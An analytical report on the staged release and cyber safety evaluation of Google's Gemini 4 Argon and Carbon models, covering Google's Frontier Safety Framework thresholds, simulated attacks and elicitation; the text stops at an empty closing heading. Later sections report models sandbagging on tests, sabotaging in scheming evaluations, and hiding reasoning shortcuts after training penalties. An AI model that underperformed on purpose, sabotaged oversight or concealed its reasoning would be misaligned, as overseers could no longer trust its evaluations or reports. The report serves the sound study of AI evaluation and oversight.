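# Safety evaluations and safeguards for Gemini 4 Carbon's dual-use cyber capabilities

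## What Google released and what it published

Gemini 4 Carbon is an AI model that Google announced on 28 October 2026 and opened to paying customers on 10 November. Google designed it for software engineering and cybersecurity. It works as an agent, which means that when given a task, it runs tools, reads the results and tries again. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's teams had seen it spend days investigating and fixing bugs in large codebases. Google also says that Carbon is better than its earlier models at finding security flaws, judging whether an attacker could exploit them, and writing fixes.

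Intruders need most of the same abilities as defenders. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser for the browser's developers can find it just as well for someone who wants to read other people's messages. Such a skill is called a dual-use cyber capability. In response, Google added safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals and monitoring, and let a group of cyber defenders use Carbon before selling it more widely.

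Google released Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same two steps a few weeks earlier and published a long safety report on it. Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's, so anyone assessing Carbon has to read a good deal about Argon. But Google says Carbon is the more capable of the two, especially in security work, so a reassuring test result for Argon does not automatically apply to Carbon.

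### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A hypothetical but ordinary flaw shows why defenders' work is so hard to separate from attackers'. Suppose a program opens image files, each with a caption. The programmer reserved memory for 256 characters and wrote code that copies the caption there, using a number in the file as the caption's length without checking it. If that number is 5,000, the program can write past the end of the reserved memory and over whatever is stored next to it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that weakens its security. It can go years without causing harm because legitimate files have short captions.

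The first step is to find the bug, which attackers and defenders do in the same way. A person or a model can read the code for places that copy data without checking its length, or feed the program thousands of deliberately broken files and see which ones crash it.

A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could break in, though. Many flaws sit in code that no outsider can reach, or do nothing worse than stop the program. The next step is to work out what lies beyond the reserved memory, and whether someone who controls the file can use it to control what the program does next. If so, that person can construct an image that makes the program carry out instructions hidden inside it. Such an image is an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Defenders as well as attackers want exploits, because a suspected flaw may turn out to be nothing, and a working exploit shows that it is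 real. In *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, O'Shei (2026) writes that proving an exploit is "the cleanest way to confirm a flaw", but that it also turns Carbon into an offensive tool.

The defender then writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Here it might be a single line that rejects the file if its declared length is over 256. The defender runs the exploit again on the patched program. If the exploit fails and ordinary pictures still open, the patch is probably good, and the defender can send it to users. An attacker doesn't need to write a patch but can learn from reading one, because the changed line shows where the flaw was and many users will not have installed the update yet.

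Defenders and attackers both need to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but a defender can stop once a harmless demonstration succeeds. An attacker still has to make the exploit reliable on other people's machines, get the file to a victim and avoid detection. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with those later steps with little effect on defenders. Refusing to help with discovery and exploitation would make the model much less useful for repair.

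The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, describes the use of language models for cybersecurity as "inherently dual use" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It adds that a capability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice later. The introduction to the Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that AI can speed up the discovery and patching of flaws, but can also lower barriers for malicious actors who want to exploit known flaws or find new ways into systems. If a task does not reveal the user's purpose, a developer has to consider other things, such as who the user is. This is the reasoning behind a staged release, in which a developer gives the model to successively larger groups, with time in between to learn and adjust.

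### Who had access, and when

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), a post by Google's chief AI architect, described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". At that stage only approved cybersecurity partners could use it, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). They got access through Google's Fairwind Program, which gives governments and selected partners early access for defensive work. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, in a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

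Carbon followed fifteen days later. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first users as a small group of cyber defenders. Google planned to add more trusted partners gradually through Fairwind, then gather feedback and refine the safeguards before a general release, for which it gave no date. TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, records only the promise that developers, businesses and consumers would get access "as soon as possible".

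That turned out to mean 10 November.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | Approved cybersecurity partners, through Fairwind |
| 13 October | Argon | Developers, businesses and scientists; consumers through paid products |
| 28 October | Carbon | A subset of cyber defenders, with more Fairwind partners to follow |
| 10 November | Carbon | Developers, businesses and scientists; consumers with a Google AI Ultra subscription |

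Carbon was "widely available" only to paying developers and businesses, according to Kovacs's *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (2026). Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026) lists three access routes: the programming interface in Google AI Studio, the business version of Gemini, and Antigravity, a Google coding product, where the model was still rolling out to AI Ultra subscribers. Requiring payment limits misuse less than one might hope, because a subscription reveals little about what a customer intends.

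Both models became widely available thirteen days after they were announced. Google had said it would use Carbon's restricted period to collect feedback and improve the safeguards. The time needed for that might vary with what the defenders found, so the equal intervals suggest a fixed schedule. They do not prove one, and a fixed period can still be long enough to catch serious problems.

### The documents

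Google publishes two kinds of document on the safety of its models: model cards and safety reports. A model card is a short, structured overview, which Google may update when it revises the model. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for another model in the Gemini range, Google DeepMind says such cards are meant to give essential information, including known limitations, approaches to mitigation and safety performance. A safety report is much longer, and in it Google has to justify its conclusions. It covers the harms Google is worried about, how somebody might use the model to bring them about, which tests Google ran, how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, and what Google concluded. Readers can learn from a card that Google tested for cyber risk and roughly how the model did, but they need the report to judge whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

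Google previously published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) separately from the Gemini 3 Pro model card.

The rules behind such reports are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, a set of protocols for severe risks from the company's most capable models. It covers cybersecurity, among other areas, and defines levels of ability at which a model may need extra protection. Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists earlier versions from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. The FSF explains what Google commits to check. Version 3.1 predates both Gemini 4 announcements by more than five months and contains no results for either model.

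The main source for results is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, dated October 2026, which runs to more than ninety pages. The parts described here all concern Argon. One chapter describes the protective measures: training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, controls on the model's own conduct, and trusted access through Fairwind. The longest chapter assesses severe risks, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of human control over the model. Its cybersecurity section is about seven pages long, with headings for threat models, the assessment against Google's critical capability level, elicitation, and independent outside testing. Unlike the cybersecurity section, the section on chemical and biological weapons has a heading on whether the model noticed that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose.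 A later part of the report, on whether the safeguards against misuse work, has roughly two pages specific to cyber, besides a general explanation of method.

Google issued a shorter companion on 13 October, the day Argon opened to the public. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

Google published less about Carbon itself. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the main document, is a blog post of 28 October that served as both product launch and safety statement. It describes the model's engineering and security abilities, reports scores on three outside benchmarks for finding, exploiting and patching flaws, and gives the terms of access and the price. On safety, Pogorelec reports that Carbon uses Argon's framework of model training, real-time defences against misuse, resistance to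 malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Google also gave figures on Carbon's conduct, such as how often it cheats on coding tasks or makes unsupported claims. Those figures measure reliability and have little bearing on whether a determined attacker could get the model's help, since a model that is honest with its users can still help one of them carry out an attack.

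Google published two more posts with the wide release on 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (Google, 2026) promoted the model's "frontier performance in cybersecurity" to people who build software on it. Thirteen days earlier, Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity at Google, had cited Carbon's skill in discovering and patching vulnerabilities as a reason to give Fairwind partners access before the wide release, in remarks quoted by Franzen.

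### The search for a Carbon model card

No technical report accompanied the restricted release. Franzen noted this on 28 October, adding that Google had not disclosed the model's size or a technical specification like the one it publishes for Argon. Searches for a Carbon model card or safety report after the wide release also found neither. On 23 November, almost two weeks after Carbon went on general sale, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed Argon, with a date of 13 October, but not Carbon.

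Such a document may still exist. The newest entry in the index was from 5 November, before the wide release, so the list may have been out of date. Google could also have published a card elsewhere or shared a report privately with its partners.

It is also possible that Google regards the Argon report as covering the whole Gemini 4 family. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with additional reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. That policy might explain a missing report, but it explains a missing card less well, because Google has usually issued cards even for small steps within a family. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the index has separate entries for them dated less than three weeks apart.

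Argon is the more telling comparison. Its model card is dated the day of its wide release and its safety report the same month, so a business that signed up in mid-October could soon read how Google had tested the model for cyber risk. For a business that signed up for Carbon on 10 November, the closest equivalents were a launch post and a report about the previous model.

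## The cyber capability thresholds in Google's framework

Version 3.1 of the FSF defines only one critical capability level (CCL) for cyber attacks, called "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", meaning that it gives attackers enough help "for additional expected harm at severe scale". According to a footnote, Google measures this help against a world "without generative AI", rather than against what attackers could already do with earlier models.

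Google puts no figures on "sufficient", "high impact" or "severe". Google DeepMind wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* that the harms it means can be economic, physical, psychological or societal. An attack that stopped a country's card payments for a week, for example, might therefore count as severe even if it killed no one.

The wording about expected harm is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the increase itself has to be severe or that any real increase in the risk of severe attacks is enough. The level is much harder to reach under the first reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 3%. Expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, rises by $200 million a year. Most people would call the attack severe, but they might not say the same of the increase.

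Google probably did not replace version 3.1 of its framework before it announced Gemini 4. On 23 September, a week before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list. Searches found no later edition. The contents pages of Google's October report on Argon also list assessments against tracked capability levels, which Google introduced in version 3.1. This evidence is weaker for Gemini 4 Carbon, which came later.

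### What each threshold triggers

To set a CCL, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities that would make one of them possible. The CCL describes what a model can do without protections, so Google can release a model that has reached the cyber CCL if it adds enough protection first.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL to give warning that a model might reach the CCL unnoticed before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on test results, but in version 3.1 Google also allows for expert judgement and other information.

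A model that reaches a tracked capability level (TCL) may already be capable of contributing to harm that is "significant but not severe". Alert thresholds also lie below the CCLs, but a model that crosses one may soon be capable of contributing to severe harm. Version 3.1 has one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models that might evade human oversight. It has none for cyber, though Google says it may add more TCLs.

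| Threshold | What it indicates | What Google then does | In the cyber domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment | Judges how close the model is, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan | Set below Cyber uplift level 1 |
| TCL | Without protections, the model may raise the risk of significant harm | Adds safeguards in proportion and assesses the remaining risk | None |
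| CCL | Without protections, the model may raise the risk of severe harm | Adds safeguards, makes a written case that they suffice, and protects the model from theft | Cyber uplift level 1 |

The lack of a cyber TCL matters for ordinary crime. A model that made it cheaper to extort money from small firms could do significant harm in total without making any severe attack more likely. No level in the FSF would require Google to guard against this harm, though the company might still do so under its other policies.

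After a model crosses an alert threshold, the response plan will usually include extra safeguards. However, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but an outsider who learns that a model has not crossed the threshold also needs to know whether Google has moved it.

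Reaching the CCL has heavier consequences, which fall into two groups. One group is deployment mitigations, which are measures against misuse by people with access to the model, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks and account closures. Google tests these measures, then assesses the remaining risk by considering how well they work, how likely misuse is, how many people will have access, what other public models can do, and how often similar misuse has happened. For a model at a CCL, Google also needs a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking by others, that the severe risks are now acceptably low. These requirements apply when Google gives a model to people outside the company but, for misuse risks such as cyber, not when its own staff use it.

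Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. For the cyber CCL, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This builds on the second level of a scheme by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds measures against dishonest insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. These measures include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response.

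Google stops at Level 2+, whose extra measures are mainly for non-state attackers, although it writes that a model able to give great help with cyber attacks might interest "well-resourced state actors". It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the damage from a theft, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. In effect, Google accepts some risk that a government steals such a model. It may also use less than Level 2+ if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

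### When Google has to test a model, and who decides

Google commits to a full assessment, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for the particular dangers Google has identified. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing time, because an attacker would do the same.

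Google may skip the full assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it judges the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached the CCL. It could therefore give a model like Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders before completing the full assessment.

The rules are also looser for later versions of a model. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs a new full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If Carbon and Argon share a training run, Carbon's greater skill in security work would not by itself have obliged Google to repeat the full assessment. If they don't, Carbon is a new model and needed its own full assessment before the wide release.

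If the assessment shows that a model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google deems its severe risks acceptable without further argument. If the model has reached the cyber CCL, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether to release it, but Google does not say which people or committee this is. Google may involve outside experts and governments where it thinks this appropriate, and it aims to inform the authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

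### From amateurs to expected harm

The cyber level has changed a good deal since version 1.0 of the framework, from May 2024, which had two cyber levels. A model would reach one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure.

In version 2.0, released in February 2025, Google kept the automation level but removed the reference to amateurs from the other level. A model would now reach that level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

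In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google removed the automation level and the factor of ten, and adopted the present wording about expected harm. In version 3.1, Google kept that wording and only raised the recommended security from Level 2 to Level 2+ and changed how it might respond to a model that crosses the alert threshold while still far from the CCL. It might now move the threshold, whereas under version 3.0 it might have added further assessments.

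The current wording is closer to what people care about, since a cheaper attack matters only if it leads to more harm. It is also harder to check. An outsider could try to estimate whether a model made an attack ten times cheaper, but whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale" depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

### Measuring uplift by the cost of an attack

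The cost of an attack is still a practical place to start. A serious attack is a chain of tasks, each of which takes skilled people's time. The attackers study the target, find a way in, build or buy an exploit, move from the first computer to the ones they want to reach, avoid detection and do the damage. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write out scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages and the likely impact. Companies can then look for bottlenecks, the stages where AI would help the attackers most.

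A hypothetical attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 goes to its most expensive step, such as building a reliable exploit. A model that cuts the cost of this step to $6,000 lowers the total to $46,000, a 54% reduction. Another step, such as writing convincing emails to the target's staff, costs $5,000. A model that does this step perfectly and for free lowers the total by only 5%.

More generally, if a step accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and a model cuts the cost of that step by a factor of *k*, the total falls by a fraction *s* × (1 − 1/*k*). For the exploit, this is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The saving can't exceed *s*, however capable the model is at that step. Testers can therefore learn little from a strong result on a test of one skill until they know what share of a real attack's cost that skill accounts for.

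The example also shows how demanding the old factor of ten was. The total would have to fall to $10,000, but the steps other than the exploit cost $40,000 between them. Even a model that built exploits for free would leave the attack at four times the required total, so it would have to help with most of the chain to meet the standard. Making one step cheaper also makes help with the others worth relatively more. Once the exploit costs $6,000, the emails make up about 11% of the total instead of 5%.

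The average cost of a successful attack depends on how often attempts fail, as well as on the cost of each attempt. If the $100,000 attack works one time in ten, the attackers pay $1 million on average for each success. A model that doubles their success rate halves that to $500,000, even if no single step becomes cheaper. Testers who looked only at labour costs would miss this saving.

Arithmetic is less useful for the last step of the reasoning, from cost to harm. A government that wanted to carry out the attack could probably already afford it at $100,000, while a criminal gang with a budget of $50,000 could afford it at $46,000 but not at $100,000. A modest further saving might change nothing or bring in dozens of gangs, depending on how many are just short of the money. Cheaper attacks also let the same people attack more often, and a model that runs an attack largely by itself could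 make the attackers' working hours much less of a limit. Nobody has good data on most of this, and Google concedes in version 3.1 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### How earlier Gemini models did

Before Gemini 4, several of Google's models had crossed the cyber alert threshold, but none of the three main ones had reached the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did so later that year. ConductAtlas, a site that reproduces and analyses company documents, quotes the model card for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the card, Google reported that the model had better cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but still fell short of "the levels of uplift required for the CCL". Google also said it was continuing to deploy mitigations.

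Google defines the alert threshold as only "marginally" below the CCL, and says a model that crosses it may be followed by one that reaches the CCL in the foreseeable future. Yet three successive models crossed the threshold without reaching the CCL. The threshold may have been cautious, or progress on Google's tests may not have translated into much help with whole attacks. Google also changed the CCL between first assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the factor of ten still applied, and assessing Gemini 3 Pro, when the CCL was based on expected harm. Because of this change, the same verdict on both models does not show that they were equally far below a fixed level of capability.

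Outsiders learned little from the news that the later models had crossed the alert threshold, since their predecessors had crossed it too. The important information was how Google then decided that the uplift was insufficient.

### Three hard cases

A model that is useful to experts but not to novices might save a skilled intruder weeks of work on an exploit but produce output that an amateur can't use. The wording of version 1.0, which referred to amateurs, would not have covered such a model. Under version 3.1 it could reach the CCL, because the cyber level does not specify who the attacker is. The CCL for chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, is restricted to help for "low to medium resourced actors". Testing only whether beginners can now carry out attacks would therefore be too narrow for cyber. There are few experts, which limits the extra harm, but they are the people most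 able to do severe damage.

The threshold is harder to apply to a model that helps defenders as much as attackers. If "expected harm" means the net effect on the world, faster patching should count in the model's favour, and a model that helped both sides equally might add no harm. But Google defines the level by uplift with attacks and does not explain in version 3.1 how to subtract the benefits of defence. It mentions automated defence only when arguing against stricter protection of the weights.

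Even if a model helps attackers and defenders equally, the effects may be unequal, because an attacker can keep using an exploit against organisations that are slow to install the patch. The safer reading of the framework is that such a model can reach the critical capability level (CCL), and that its value to defenders is relevant to how Google should release it.

The third case is a model that is no better than tools already available to everyone. If those tools are conventional programs, such as free software that scans networks for known flaws, the baseline of a world without generative AI includes them, and the model provides little or no uplift. If they are other companies' AI models, the baseline excludes them, so the model may reach the CCL even though it gives attackers nothing new.

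Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, a new release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Google recognises a version of this problem and writes that some protections benefit society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. However, the FSF cannot bind other companies, and it lets Google treat a competitor's lax release as a reason to accept more risk.

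### Criticism of version 3.1

The most detailed published criticism is in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research group. The author considers the new version a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the TCLs and the higher security level, and finds the risk management process easier to follow.

The main complaint in the GovAI analysis is about accountability. Google's new governance section is a single paragraph, where the company says it has defined responsibilities and escalation procedures. It does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside experts may take part "as needed", but Google does not say when that is or what information they would get. The analysis contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of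 its risk reports under certain conditions.

The GovAI author also objects that Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm in its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The objection also applies to cyber, where reaching the threshold depends on what counts as "severe" and there is no lower level for a model that falls just short. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Google belongs, acknowledges that companies find it hard to set thresholds for advanced cyber risks and to evaluate models against them.

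Google's best defence is that version 3.1 describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing and commits Google to reviewing the FSF at least once a year. A precise number might also be worse than none if it measured the wrong thing, as the factor of ten arguably did, since a much smaller saving could bring in many new attackers. These points answer the complaint about vague thresholds better than the one about governance, because Google doesn't need better science to say which committee can stop a release.

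## Whether the Gemini 4 models reached the cyber threshold

Google reportedly cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon reached the cyber CCL. In February 2026, it said Gemini 3.1 Pro still fell short of that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time.

Google does not appear to have published a finding on Gemini 4 Carbon, at least not in a model card or safety report. But Carbon is stronger than Argon in security work, so if Argon may have reached the CCL, Carbon may have too.

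### Twelve simulated attacks

The AI news site Implicator reported that Argon succeeded in all 12 simulated attacks, citing the post by Dragan and Popa. In such tests, testers typically build a practice network, give the model a goal, such as copying a protected file, and check whether it succeeds.

Earlier Gemini models did much worse on such tests. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including only one of the 12 rated hard. An outside company had built the challenges and kept them private, which lowered the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. The 12 hard challenges may be unrelated to Argon's 12 attacks, so the results do not establish a rise from one to 12 on the same test.

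Twelve attacks is a small sample, since a model that succeeds in 78% of such attacks would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

The number of attempts matters even more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. If it gets one attempt at each of 12 attacks, its chance of completing them all is about one in 240 million. If it gets ten attempts at each and only one has to work, its chance of completing a given attack rises to 89%, and its chance of completing all 12 rises to about 26%.

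Allowing many attempts is fair when a real attacker could also retry freely, such as when looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer. It is less fair for a break-in at a guarded company, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

An attack on a practice network is also much easier if nobody is watching for intruders or if the model starts with a stolen password. Tests of AI cyber ability have tended to focus on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect other parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection. A model could therefore complete all 12 attacks without showing that it could stay hidden in a bank's systems for a month.

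The score alone does not show which of these conditions applied to Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about two pages to assessing the model against the cyber CCL, compared with about five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and eleven for harmful manipulation. A short assessment can be sound, but it has less room to describe each network and what counted as success.

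Even good simulations differ from real networks. Axios quotes a warning that testers are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

There is also some evidence from real software. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. This shows that the model's skill at finding flaws extends beyond practice networks. But finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and the result would be more informative if we knew how many other programs the model had searched and how many false alarms it had raised.

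### From test results to a verdict

The CCL concerns expected harm in the world, so even a full description of the tests would not be enough to determine whether Argon reached it. Google also needs an argument that connects the tests to that harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out such an argument for a developer who wants to show that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer starts with risk models, which describe how someone could use the model to cause harm. The developer uses these to derive proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of a real attack, and decides under what conditions the model will attempt them. The developer then connects the results to the main claim through a series of smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

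For example, a risk model might describe a criminal gang that shuts down a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. A proxy task might be to get from one infected office computer to the server that holds the backups. If the AI model fails every attempt, despite good tools and plenty of time, the developer can argue that it would not help the gang much with this step. If it also fails at the other difficult steps, the developer can argue that it adds little to the risk of the whole attack.

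If the model succeeds at every proxy task, the argument fails, because the developer can no longer point to a step that the model can't do. But this success doesn't prove that the model would cause additional severe harm. Proving that would require showing that its skill carries over to defended networks and that it would help real attackers enough to change what they do. A developer that can't support either conclusion can say only that it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

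In its risk model for Gemini 3 Pro, Google estimated the cost of each step of a high-impact attack. Suppose severe harm would become noticeably more likely if the cost of the hypothetical $100,000 attack fell below $50,000. If a model's success on practice networks carries over fully to real ones, it might cut the cost to $20,000. If real defenders stop it at most steps, the cost might fall only to $85,000. The testers then can't tell whether the model brings the cost below $50,000, even if they know exactly how it did on the practice networks.

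More simulations of the same kind would do little to resolve this. Trials against networks with alert human defenders would help more, as would evidence of how criminals use similar models.

### What each verdict requires

The FSF is clear about what follows if a model has or hasn't reached the cyber CCL, but less clear about a model in between.

| Verdict | Meaning | What version 3.1 requires before a wide release |
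|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Even without protections, the model gives attackers too little help | No further justification, though crossing the alert threshold still leads to a response plan |
| Reached | Without protections, the model gives attackers enough help to add severe harm | Safeguards, a safety case, protection of the weights and an internal decision to accept the remaining risk |
| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence fits either of the other verdicts | No separate rule for cyber |

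On a lenient reading, a model in the third row has crossed only the alert threshold. Google would then need a response plan but not a safety case, because nobody has shown that the model reached the CCL.

On a strict reading, Google has to treat the model as if it had reached the CCL. Google accepts a model below every threshold without further argument because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google can't say this about a model that might have those capabilities.

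The strict reading makes more sense. Under the lenient one, a company that tested its model badly would have fewer obligations than one that tested it well, because poor tests are more likely to be inconclusive.

Google seems to have acted broadly in line with the strict reading for Argon, judging by the contents pages of its report. They list tests of the safeguards against misuse for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but not for harmful manipulation, which Google also assessed against a CCL. This suggests that Google thought it had to rely on safeguards for cyber, as well as on limits to the model's ability. It doesn't show that Google wrote a full safety case, since none of the cyber headings mentions one.

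Google could remove the ambiguity by slightly rewording the cyber CCL to resemble its TCL for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that threshold if, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. With similar wording in the cyber CCL, Google's reported conclusion about Argon would mean that the model had reached the cyber CCL.

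OpenAI has used nearly the same phrase about Astra, a model it had not yet released. It wrote that Astra's results in preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in its own framework. OpenAI defines that level more specifically than Google defines its threshold. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

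So the same wording from the two companies does not mean their models are equally dangerous. A model that needed constant direction from skilled people could reach Google's CCL if it made those people much more productive, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", where it placed earlier models, while Google has only one cyber level.

### Elicitation

A properly run test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because somebody else may get the model to complete a task it failed by using better tools, more computing time or clearer instructions. A claim that a model is below the CCL therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do.

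Slater, whose company tests AI systems by continually attacking them, told Axios that additional training and human expertise had enabled the company's AI agents to surpass every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Someone who tested the agents at the start of those four weeks would presumably have found them much weaker. Ordinary customers may not be able to train a commercial model this way, but someone who had stolen its weights could.

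Small improvements at each step also compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the model has a 60% chance of completing each one. It will complete the whole attack about 8% of the time. If better tools raise its chance at each step to 90%, that figure rises to about 59%. The testers might see only the 8% result and underestimate how often attackers with better tools would succeed.

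Google acknowledges in the FSF that other people "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing the risk, so it says its evaluations have to be conservative. Testers have only weeks and a limited budget, while millions of people may use a model after its release and can share what works. Setting an alert threshold below the CCL gives some protection, but only if the gap between the two is larger than the improvement outsiders can achieve over the testers' results.

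Refusals can also lower a score. If a model declines to attack the practice network, testers learn something about its safeguards but little about its skill. The CCL concerns a model without protections, so testers need either a version that doesn't refuse or a reliable way to get around the refusals.

If Argon really completed all 12 attacks, weak elicitation is no reason for comfort, because better tools could only have made the model look more capable, for instance by letting it finish faster or with less compute. The cyber section of the Google report has about a page on elicitation, which matters most for any harder test that Argon failed.

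The lower bound applies only to the task the testers set. A score can overstate a model's ability if the answers have leaked into its training data, or if the model finds a shortcut in the test software, such as a file containing the solution. A model that can break into a practice network may still be unable to break into a real one with good defenders.

### When a model recognises a test

A model might score below its ability because it has poor tools or because it fails deliberately, which researchers often call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test and expects a high score on a dangerous skill to lead to restrictions or retraining could give wrong answers or stop trying. Sandbagging is harder to deal with than weak elicitation because better tools would not help.

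The cyber section of Google's Argon report has no heading on this problem, unlike the section on chemical and biological weapons. Google may have covered cyber in its general discussion of elicitation. It may also have considered the problem when assessing Argon against the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. That TCL concerns whether a model can discover and use details of its situation and get around basic oversight, which is roughly what it would need to do to underperform without anyone noticing.

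The missing heading matters little for the 12 simulated attacks, because a model can fail on purpose but can't break into a network without the ability to do so. Deliberate failure would be a concern if Argon had failed some tests and Google had relied on those failures, and a much greater concern if Google said that Argon was below the CCL.

Models that recognise a test sometimes act more safely and sometimes less safely, according to a reader's comment summarising the findings of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. In one case, a model apparently decided that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and that it should pass. According to the same comment, the models committed less sabotage when the instructions no longer contained phrases such as "sandboxed environment".

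That work was about how Gemini models behave rather than how skilled they are, and the comment mentions Gemini 3.1 but neither Gemini 4 model. Still, it suggests a useful check for cyber tests, in which testers run the same attack with and without the clues that give the test away and compare the scores. A large difference would mean at least one score poorly predicts what the model would do for a real attacker.

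Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, in case it mentions a plan to fail. This works only if the model hasn't learned to leave such plans out. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about taking shortcuts in its reasoning. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

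They also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that would deliberately fail a cyber test might also misbehave in other ways. But it is only indirect evidence about the cyber tests, and Argon might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

The usual answer to these worries is that the models are not yet capable enough to deceive their testers reliably. Google has argued, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, so Google can't simply reuse it for Gemini 4.

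### From Argon to Carbon

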